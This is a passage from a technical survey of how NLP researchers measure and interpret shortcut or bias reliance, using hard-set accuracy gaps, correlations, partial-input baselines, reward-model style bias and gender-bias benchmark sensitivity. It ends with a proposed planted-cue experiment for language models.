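On MNLI, an ordinary large model can have the same gap as a debiased small one. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 91.46 percent on MNLI and 88.43 percent on its hard set for the 11-billion-parameter T5, a gap of 3.0 points. Utama and colleagues' BERT model trained with a product of experts has the same gap but is about 9 points less accurate on the full test. With fastText's accuracy of 53.9 percent as *b*, T5's gap is about 30 percent of the highest possible value and the debiased BERT's is about 15 percent, so by this measure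 T5 still has more of the pattern that reliance would produce. But DAM's figure on MNLI is about 50 percent, so T5 has improved on DAM there by more than its higher accuracy alone explains.

### Over-correction

Debiasing can go too far and make a model avoid the label that a cue suggests. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of pairs correctly without using the cue, and the easy set makes up 67 percent of the test. If the model follows the cue on the remaining 10 percent, it scores 100 percent on easy pairs and 90 on hard ones, so the gap between its accuracy on the full test and on hard pairs is 6.7 points. If it instead picks one of the other two labels, it scores 90 percent on easy pairs and 95 on hard ones, because half of its picks on hard pairs are right. The gap is then −3.4 points.

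With three labels, avoiding a cue moves the gap only half as far as following it. If a model follows the cue on 5 percent of pairs and avoids it on 10 percent, the two effects cancel, and only a counterfactual test would reveal that the model relies on the cue.

An overconfident bias-only model can cause over-correction. The product of experts in effect divides the true label probabilities by the bias-only model's. Suppose 80 percent of the hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions and the rest are split evenly between the other two labels. If the bias-only model predicts these same proportions, the quotients are equal, and the main model gives each label the same probability from the hypothesis alone. If the bias-only model instead gives contradiction 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the quotients are 0.89, 2 and 2. After normalization, the main model's probabilities from the hypothesis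 alone are 0.18 for contradiction and 0.41 for each other label.

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) analyses this problem mathematically. Its results suggest that overconfidence in the bias-only model can explain why debiased models lose accuracy on ordinary data, and that making the bias-only model's probabilities more accurate can improve the debiased model on both ordinary and OOD tests. Before debiasing, researchers can check whether the labels to which the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.90 are correct about 90 percent of the time.

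Over-correction could explain the generative BART classifier's gap of −2.36 on SNLI. Avoiding the cue's label on about 7 percent of pairs would produce it. But this classifier never trained against a bias-only model, so it isn't obvious why it would avoid that label. Wrong labels could also explain the gap if they are more common among easy pairs. Vu and colleagues checked 527 SNLI test pairs for a different purpose, and they rejected each of the three labels less often among the hard pairs than in the whole sample. Only 176 of the pairs they checked were hard, so this pattern needs checking on a larger sample.

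### Opposite biases that cancel

A hypothesis-only model combines many cues, and the gap averages over all of them. Suppose half of a test's pairs contain a negation and the other half a purpose clause, and each cue points to the correct label in 67 percent of its pairs. A debiased model still relies on negations, so on those pairs it scores 95 percent when the cue is right and 80 percent when it is wrong. It has over-corrected for purpose clauses, so there it scores 80 percent when the cue is right and 95 percent when it is wrong. The gap is 10 points for negations and −10 for purpose clauses. On the whole test, the model scores 87.5 percent on both easy and hard pairs, so Δ and ρ are both zero.

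Even a single feature can produce two biases. Most work on word overlap concerns pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, which models tend to label as entailment. Rajaee and colleagues covered the full range of overlap. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on all of SNLI, and grouped the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They counted both neutral pairs and contradictions as "not entailed". These are some of the accuracies in percent.

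| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80 to under 100 percent | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40 to under 60 percent | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Over 0 to under 20 percent | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The familiar overlap bias is extreme at full overlap but nearly disappears once a few words differ. At low overlap, both models instead favor non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. BERT gets only 55.5 percent of the entailed pairs right when fewer than a fifth of the words are shared. HANS can't detect this bias because its hypotheses use only words from the premise.

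Rajaee and colleagues then tried three debiasing methods: training for longer, further training on examples that a simple model never learned or soon forgot, and the product of experts. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3 to 62.2 percent and lowered it on the entailed ones from 98.5 to 71.6. The difference between the two halves of HANS fell from 69 points to 9, which would make the model seem nearly unbiased, but at low overlap all three methods did about as badly as ordinary training.

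Part of the difference at low overlap has causes other than reliance on a cue. Two of the three labels count as "not entailed", so random guessing would score 67 percent on those pairs and 33 percent on the entailed ones. The entailed pairs are also naturally harder. For example, one pair rewords "several young people" playing poker at a table as "youthful human beings" gathered around a flat surface. Still, a model that avoids "entailment" when few words match will fail on paraphrases, and a user who had seen only its HANS score would not know this.

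An overlap-only bias model, like the one Asael and colleagues used, covers both low and high overlap, so its hard set can include entailed pairs with low overlap as well as non-entailed pairs with high overlap. But a single gap for the whole set could still fail to show that a model over-corrects at full overlap and keeps the reverse bias. Reporting accuracy for each level of overlap and each label, as in the table, avoids this problem.

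### A bias-only model that misses the cue

The gap also depends on which bias-only model defines the hard set. *FarsTail* (Amirkhani, AzariJafari and colleagues, 2020) presents a Persian NLI dataset built from university exam questions and uses two bias-only models to define two hard sets from its 1,564 test pairs. One model reads only the hypothesis and is 55.3 percent accurate. The other sees only a score for how similar the two sentences' words are and is 56.5 percent accurate.

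| | Similarity model right | Similarity model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only model right | 497 | 368 |
| Hypothesis-only model wrong | 386 | 313 |

The two models classify 754 pairs, or 48 percent of the test, differently as easy or hard. As a result, a model that relies entirely on one bias can look unbiased when measured against the other. For example, the similarity model uses only the overlap cue by construction. It gets 883 of the 1,564 pairs right, or 56.5 percent, and 386 of the 699 pairs in the hypothesis-only hard set, or 55.2 percent. Its gap is 1.2 points, and its correlation with the hypothesis-only model is 0.02. By Asael and colleagues' criteria, these values indicate an unbiased model, which is correct for the hypothesis-only bias.

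For models that read both sentences, the choice of hard set matters less but can still change the result. A multilingual version of BERT scores 83.4 percent on the full test, 78.1 on the hypothesis-only hard set and 75.0 on the similarity hard set, so its gap is 5.3 points with the first hard set and 8.3 with the second. For an older network, HBMP, the two gaps are almost equal, at 12.5 and 12.4. Scores are usually lower on the similarity hard set, and Amirkhani and colleagues conclude that the models exploit overlap more than cues in the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

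A bias-only model that sees just one part of the input can't detect some cues that depend on both parts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the combination reveals the label. For example, A with B means entailment, while A with F means contradiction. In an extreme version, the code words are the whole input. A hypothesis-only model can then do no better than chance, so the easy and hard sets it defines are an arbitrary division of the test. A model that has memorized the nine combinations scores 100 percent on both sets, so the gap is zero even though the model has learned nothing about language.

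Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was 70.1 percent accurate. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicts "contradiction" without being given the premise's description of the boy. The added noun can sometimes help a human reader too, although Feng and colleagues regard it as useless to one. For example, "train" is some evidence that a boy is playing with toys, so part of the 15 percent may reflect sensible guesses of that kind. Still, an ordinary model has access to all such combinations of premise words and hypothesis, and a hypothesis-only hard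 set isn't designed to detect them.

The problem gets worse if debiasing makes a model switch to another cue, as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments with planted cues. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites further evidence that reducing one shortcut can increase dependence on others, and lists measuring such effects as an open problem. Using several bias-only models helps only with cues someone has thought of.

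### Tests where the cue is missing

A test can reveal reliance on a cue only if the cue is present and points to the wrong answer in some examples. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is 90 percent accurate without a cue. When a cue is present, the model copies the cue's answer on 20 percent of examples and answers the rest as usual. It then scores 92 percent if the cue is always right, 82 percent if the cue is random and 72 percent if the cue is always wrong. If the test examples have no cue, the model scores 90 percent, and the drop from 92 looks negligible.

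Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, compared such tests experimentally. They set up nine tasks with photographs, such as telling insects from constructions, and added a coloured square to every training image. At a training bias of 70, 70 percent of the images in one class had a blue square and 30 percent a red one, with the proportions reversed in the other class. They trained networks at eight levels of bias from 52 to 80 and tested them with four kinds of images. They repeated the tests with new subclasses, such as tulips for a network whose training flowers were orchids, poppies and roses.

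Each value in the table is the absolute slope of a line fitted to performance against the level of training bias, so a value near zero means that the training bias made little difference.

| Squares in the test images | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, assigned as in training | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Same colours, assigned differently | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| No squares | 0.13 | 0.10 |
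| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

With the familiar colours, performance rose with the training bias if the colours kept their meaning and fell if they didn't, even at the lowest levels of bias. Without squares or with new colours, performance hardly changed. Bissoto and colleagues found a similar pattern in skin cancer images with real artefacts such as rulers and dark corners. They conclude that the networks learned the real features of the objects even when the bias was strong, but still used the colours whenever they were available. A test without the cue therefore measures whether a model has learned the task, but it can't rule out reliance on the cue.

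A borrowed NLI dataset can give a low value even when the model relies on the bias. Hypothesis-only models do no better than the majority baseline on SICK, so a model that relies on hypothesis cues may lose little there. Unfamiliar images may also lower the values, since the networks in the table were somewhat less sensitive to the squares on new subclasses.

A hard set can contain many pairs without a cue. A bias-only model still has to label these pairs, and with three labels it gets about two thirds of them wrong, which puts them in the hard set. Suppose 60 percent of the pairs in a test have a cue, and the cue is right 85 percent of the time. Then the cue is wrong in only a quarter of the hard set. If a model is 90 percent accurate without the cue and copies it on 20 percent of the pairs that have one, its accuracy would be 3.9 points lower on the hard set than on the whole test. If only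 pairs with a cue were counted, this gap would be 17 points.

The stricter, pattern-based rule of *HypoNLI* reduces this dilution but makes the test much smaller. In SNLI it yields 327 hard and 1,760 easy pairs and leaves out nearly 80 percent of the test set.

### Chance in the test and in training

A different sample of test pairs would give a somewhat different gap. The full-test score includes the hard pairs, so the two accuracies in the gap aren't independent and their standard errors can't simply be combined. But the gap also equals *b* times the easy-hard difference, so with *e* for the accuracy on the easy set,

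Δ = *b*(*e* − *h*)

The easy and hard sets have no examples in common, so their variances add up. With *b* treated as fixed, the standard error is

SE(Δ) = *b* × √( *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*(easy) + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*(hard) )

where *n* is the number of pairs in each set. SNLI has 6,563 easy and 3,261 hard pairs. For the standard BART model, *e* is 0.956 and *h* is 0.810, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points. For the generative classifier, *e* is 0.696 and *h* is 0.732, and the standard error is 0.6 points. Its gap of −2.36 then has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3.6 to −1.1, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain why it is negative. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.9.

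Smaller tests are much less precise. With 327 hard pairs, an accuracy of 80 percent on the hard set alone has a standard error of 2.2 points. On FarsTail, the standard error of the multilingual BERT model's gap is 1.1 points, so a gap of 2 points could be due to chance.

Chance also affects training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's matched development set, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average. Their accuracy varied far more on HANS. For non-entailed sentence pairs with the same words in a different order, it ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12 points. For swaps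 of subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten of these models would be expected to score about 46 percent on the reordered pairs, 18 points above the mean, without any debiasing. For HANS as a whole, the published standard deviations imply a spread of only about 2 to 3 points between runs, because most other kinds of pairs varied much less. Clark and colleagues and Utama and colleagues report larger gains, of 7 to 8 points, but comparing two single runs would still be weak evidence for a gain of 3 or 4. The gap on SNLI is more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs of the standard BART model and 0.7 for the generative one.

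With 5,000 examples of each main kind of pair, sampling noise would account for less than a point of the 12-point standard deviation on HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that models that do well on the reordered pairs and models that fail occupy separate regions of weight space. Apparently only some runs learned to use word order. A good score from one run can therefore be accurate for that model but misleading about the training method.

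The share of the spread that comes from the test rather than from training varies from case to case. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two for models that judge whether sentences are paraphrases, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-Base and BERT-Large. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. With unlimited test examples, it would be an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. A bigger test would therefore remove most of the variation for BERT-Base but little of it for BERT-Large, whose runs differed in quality.

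### Measurements that tell the causes apart

| Cause of a low value | Pattern it leaves | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Low accuracy on easy and hard pairs alike | Accuracy on the hard set, compared with ordinary training and with guessing |
| Very accurate model | Few errors, most of them on hard pairs | The gap as a share of its highest possible value |
| Over-correction | A negative gap, or one near zero while the cue still changes answers | Edits to the cue, with answers compared pair by pair |
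| Opposite biases | Positive gaps for some cues and negative gaps for others | A separate gap for each cue, and accuracy by label at each level of overlap |
| Bias-only model that misses the cue | Different gaps on different hard sets | Further bias-only models, including some that see parts of both sentences |
| Cue missing from the test | Scores that hardly depend on the bias in the training data | The same examples with the cue added at random or reversed |
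| Small test | A wide confidence interval around the gap | The standard error of the gap, or a larger hard set |
| Lucky training run | Similar standard accuracy but very different scores on hard tests | Several runs, with the mean and the spread |

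## Whether the measures work for large language models

Researchers designed the gap and the correlation for classifiers that learn one task from one known dataset. Outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, so they can't count which words predict which answers in its training data or train a bias-only model on part of it. One model also does many tasks, and a cue that is a bias in one can be useful in another. For example, word overlap is a poor guide to entailment but a good way to find the passage that answers a question. Many answers are free text, so a person or another model has to judge whether they are right. Free-text answers also have no fixed list of wrong labels to compare, so measures such as CAPA can't be used in their usual form.

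Accuracy on many older tests is also close to its ceiling. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran 12 models that read both images and text on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Average accuracy was above 90 percent on 49.7 percent of the questions. The largest possible accuracy gap shrinks as the error rate falls, so these questions can't reveal much reliance on a bias. The questions that models still fail are often flawed. All 12 models failed 695 questions, and human checks found defects such as wrong reference answers in 27.8 percent of these.

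### Answering without the question or the image

Instead of a bias-only model, researchers usually use the language model itself, giving it multiple-choice options without the question or a visual question without the image.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) did the same with an exam for Ukrainian judges, after removing the questions that one model could guess. Yuan and colleagues hid the images from five smaller models, and *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports results without the video. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

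| Test | Missing input | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Question | GPT-5 | 55.7 |
| Ukrainian judges' exam | Question | GPT-5.6 | 51.5 |
| Ukrainian judges' exam | Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | Image | Average of five models | 66.7 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | Image | Average of five models | 51.2 |
| VideoMME | Video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 |
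| MMVU | Video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.4 |

Guessing would give 25 percent on the judges' exam. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers, beat leading image-reading systems and human radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark. The model had no images, so the questions must contain strong cues. Not all tests have this problem. On the ordinary questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models score 40 to 69 percent with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it.

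A model can score above chance without using the content of the options. Llama 3.1 8B scores 29.2 percent on the judges' exam because it picks the first option 92 percent of the time, and the first option is correct slightly more often than the others. To remove the effect of such preferences, Ovcharov tested 400 questions with the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the options' content, its four accuracies must add up to 100 percent, however strongly it prefers one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 12.2 percent with the correct option first to 65.0 percent with it last, and its four accuracies added up to 142.7 percent. GPT-5.6's added up to 200.9 percent. The averages are about 36 and 50 percent, above the 25 percent expected by chance, so both models do use the options' content.

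It is less safe to count a question as guessable if any of several models answers it correctly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1 percent of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Some of these successes may be luck, because if five models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 76 percent of the time.

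### An available cue may go unused

A high score without the question shows that the options contain a cue, but the model may not use it when it also sees the question. Suppose the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Without the question, a model can pick Canberra because it is the only national capital. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it can answer correctly without that cue. One could test for reliance by keeping the options and asking for Australia's largest city instead. A model that still answers "Canberra" is probably relying on the options.

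A model can also use skill to answer correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written explanations for their answers on ARC. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the question, the guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if their answer was right and 9 percent if it was wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25 percent of hidden medical questions from their four options. Memory of the test could explain some of these results, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model chose its answer. But a hypothesis-only classifier from 2018 couldn't have reasoned or reconstructed questions like this, so its score was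 easier to interpret.

Ovcharov's results allow a more direct comparison because they include accuracy when the question is shown. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered each of 11,990 questions eight times, seeing only the options, in random order. The hard set here is the 8,128 questions it usually got wrong, and the easy set is nearly all the others. The accuracies with the question shown come from samples of up to 400 hard and 200 easy questions.

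| Model | Hard set, options only | Hard set, with question | Easy set, with question | Easy-hard difference, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 74.0 | 90.5 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 66.8 | 84.5 | 17.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0 | 47.2 | 74.5 | 27.3 |

GPT-5.6 guesses best from the options alone but has the smallest easy-hard difference. This may mean that it doesn't need the cues when it has the question, but Haiku's hard set is a poor test of GPT-5.6, which can guess half of the answers without the question. GPT-5.6's error rate of about 4 percent also limits its gap (Δ) on the whole exam to about 2 points. Gemma's large difference is also hard to interpret, because the questions that Haiku can guess may simply test better-known law.

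A better hard set for GPT-5.6 would be the questions that GPT-5.6 itself gets wrong when it sees only the answer options. One could then show it the full questions and check whether its remaining errors repeat its earlier wrong choices more often than expected by chance.

A model whose score doesn't drop when the image is removed may just be unable to do the task. On one task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models scored zero both with and without images.

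### Sentence patterns as a cue

Researchers can also build hard examples by choosing a cue and making it misleading. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues did this with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). A model might learn that questions with the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?" ask for a country. It might then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has that pattern but is meaningless.

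They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements that link pairs such as a place and its country. Each kind of link had its own template. In the test, the models had to complete pairs either in the template for that kind of link (same domain) or in the template for a different kind (cross-domain). These are the accuracies in percent for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Wording of the statement | 1B, same | 1B, cross | 7B, same | 7B, cross | 13B, same | 13B, cross |
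|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

With the training wording, using a template from another domain lowers accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Antonyms barely lower accuracy in the familiar template, so the models' answers depend little on what the statement means. But the template isn't enough by itself, since accuracy is low with random words.

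The models clearly depend on the template, but it is less clear that they are wrong to do so. Shaib and colleagues avoided hints by wording every statement neutrally, as one thing having some association with another, so the template was the best clue in the training data. When a place appears in the template for genres, little in the sentence except the place's name indicates that the answer should be a country.

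They also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of datasets rewritten as prompts with fixed templates. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85 percent in the same domain and 48 percent cross-domain, compared with 100 and 44 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 69 and 36 percent for GPT-4o. On a version of SNLI, the figures were 61 and 46 percent for OLMo-2-7B, 53 and 22 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and 44 and 21 percent for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick's same-domain and cross-domain accuracy hardly differed on either task. OLMo is the only one of these models known to have trained on the two datasets.

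The definition of the domains could produce these drops even if the models don't rely on templates. For existing models, a template counted as same-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with the template's original wording. Suppose a model gets 95 percent right on the half of the prompts that are clear and 25 percent right on the half that are confusing, and that substituting synonyms doesn't change these rates. It would then get 80 percent of the reworded versions right among prompts it first answered correctly, and 29 percent among the others. This 51-point difference would appear even though the model has no association between templates and domains. Where the training data is public, researchers could avoid this problem by grouping templates according to how often they occur with each task.

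### Irrelevant numbers in maths problems

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, made a harder version of Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, by adding one or two irrelevant conditions to each. One problem defines *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) and asks for *f*(−2) + *f*(−1) + *f*(0). The new version adds that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5. They measure reliance on misleading features by the relative drop:

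relative drop = (accuracy on the original problems − accuracy on the altered problems) / accuracy on the original problems

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the relative drop shrank from 39 percent to about 17 percent over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Unlike the gap, the relative drop can be large even for a very accurate model, because every problem has an altered version that the model could fail.

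The relative drop probably doesn't measure a bias, because the added numbers appear to be a distraction rather than a spurious feature. Fu and colleagues define spurious features as ones that correlate with the label in the data without causing it. Knowing that *a* = 7 doesn't help predict the answer to the problem, so a bias-only model would have nothing to learn from it.

A bias may still cause the errors. Most textbook problems give only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model could learn to use every number it sees. If that is the cause, the model should use the 7 or the −5 in its wrong answers, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length without numbers should cause fewer errors. If both additions cause equally many errors, distraction is the better explanation.

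Fu and colleagues found that the relative drop tended to fall as the models' reasoning improved by another measure. They counted the tasks where a model's answer depended on its written reasoning but not on a misleading hint in the question. Changes in this count had a correlation of −0.68 with changes in the relative drop (*p* = 0.065). The *p*-value is consistent with a sample of eight checkpoints, two of which are starting points where both changes are zero by definition. This is weak evidence, and a model that had only become harder to distract could show the same pattern.

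### Length and style in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In open datasets of this kind, the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63 percent of pairs, according to figures cited by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning in Practice*. They also cite evidence that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. As with the automatic marking of essays and speech, such a correlation isn't necessarily a bias.

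*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates length from correctness. It has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence answer, which states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, at 4.48. It scored the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, at 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer at 4.66.

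A pair is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A predictor that always prefers the more elaborate answer is then right on every easy pair and wrong on every hard one. Since there are equally many of each, the correlation between its outcomes and those of a reward model is

ρ = (easy accuracy − hard accuracy) / (2√(*a*(1 − *a*)))

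where *a* is the average of the reward model's easy and hard accuracy. The last column of the table uses this formula. The first three rows are from the original benchmark and the last two from Wang and colleagues. Accuracies are in percent, and guessing gives 50.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | ρ, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.45 |
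| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, debiased | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.18 |

Zero is a much better reference point here than on SNLI. The easy and hard pairs come from the same answers in different styles, so difficulty and wrong labels should affect both about equally. The match may be imperfect because a language model wrote the short versions as summaries, which can leave out errors.

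SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy in the table, but only because it scores plainer answers higher. When the styles match, it is 7 points less accurate than Skywork. A user who looked only at hard accuracy would choose the wrong model for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues debiased Gemma by estimating how each training pair affects the model's losses on the three parts of RM-Bench, then reweighting the pairs to make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and normal accuracy fell slightly. The model now relies much less on style but is no better at judging content. Because the reweighting targeted RM-Bench, the benchmark can't also serve as an independent test of reliance on style. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.0 percent.

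### Gender-bias scores that change with the background

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) studied tests that compare a model's answers about photographs of men and women. The questions are neutral, such as "Is this person selfish?" The score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women.

In four such benchmarks, the photographs of men and women differ in more than gender. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender with 71 to 81 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On photographs with the person blacked out, accuracy was 58 to 66 percent.

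Hirota and colleagues then altered these features while leaving the person's gender recognizable. On the COCO-gender benchmark, hiding 10 percent of the objects changed the score of the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B by 31 percent, and slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 percent. A change of more than 100 percent means the score switched sign or more than doubled. Lighting is only weakly related to gender in most of these benchmarks, and changing it usually had small effects. On another benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B went from the least biased model to the second most biased when objects were hidden.

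These results show that a single gap is weak evidence about gender unless it stays about the same when other features change. The same applies to the gap between scores on a full test and on its hard set. The results don't establish the correct score, since the altered photographs are no more reliable for measuring it than the originals.

Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a score changes alongside the score itself. They suggest that a model with a score of 0.05 that changes by 10 percent is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that changes by 50 percent. This is debatable, because even if the second score rose by 50 percent and the first fell by 10 percent, both would be 0.045. Reporting the range of scores is more useful than combining score and sensitivity into one number.

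### Planting a cue of known strength

An experiment with planted cues could show whether these measures work for language models. Researchers would fine-tune copies of an open model on four-option multiple-choice questions in which one option contains a marker phrase. The phrase would appear in the correct option in 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent of the training questions, depending on the copy. The 25 percent copy would have no cue to learn, because the phrase would match the correct option only as often as chance.

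Reliance can differ from training strength, so a separate test would measure it. Each question would appear twice, once with the phrase on the correct option and once on a wrong one. If a model follows the phrase on 5 percent of questions and otherwise ignores it, its accuracy differs by 5 points between the two versions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.7 points.

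They could then compute the options-only score, the gap, the correlation and the relative drop for every copy and check which of these rise with the measured reliance. The copies should also differ in size and ability, because a measure that ranks small models correctly may fail on models that score near the maximum. One copy should learn that the phrase is informative only when the question is missing. This copy would score well with the options alone but wouldn't rely on the phrase when it had the question. A measure that classified it as biased would therefore be detecting that the copy can use the phrase, not that it does so when given the question.

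For free-text tasks, the phrase could go in the prompt and point to a particular answer, as Shaib and colleagues' templates do. Their OLMo-2 experiment is close to this design, but each kind of link always had its own template in training, so the cue had only one strength. The experiment therefore can't show whether the drop in accuracy grows with reliance.

Language models pick up most of their cues from pretraining data, where the cues are spread thinly across many tasks. Fine-tuning may not reproduce that process. To test whether it does, researchers would have to pretrain small models from scratch with the planted cue mixed into the data.
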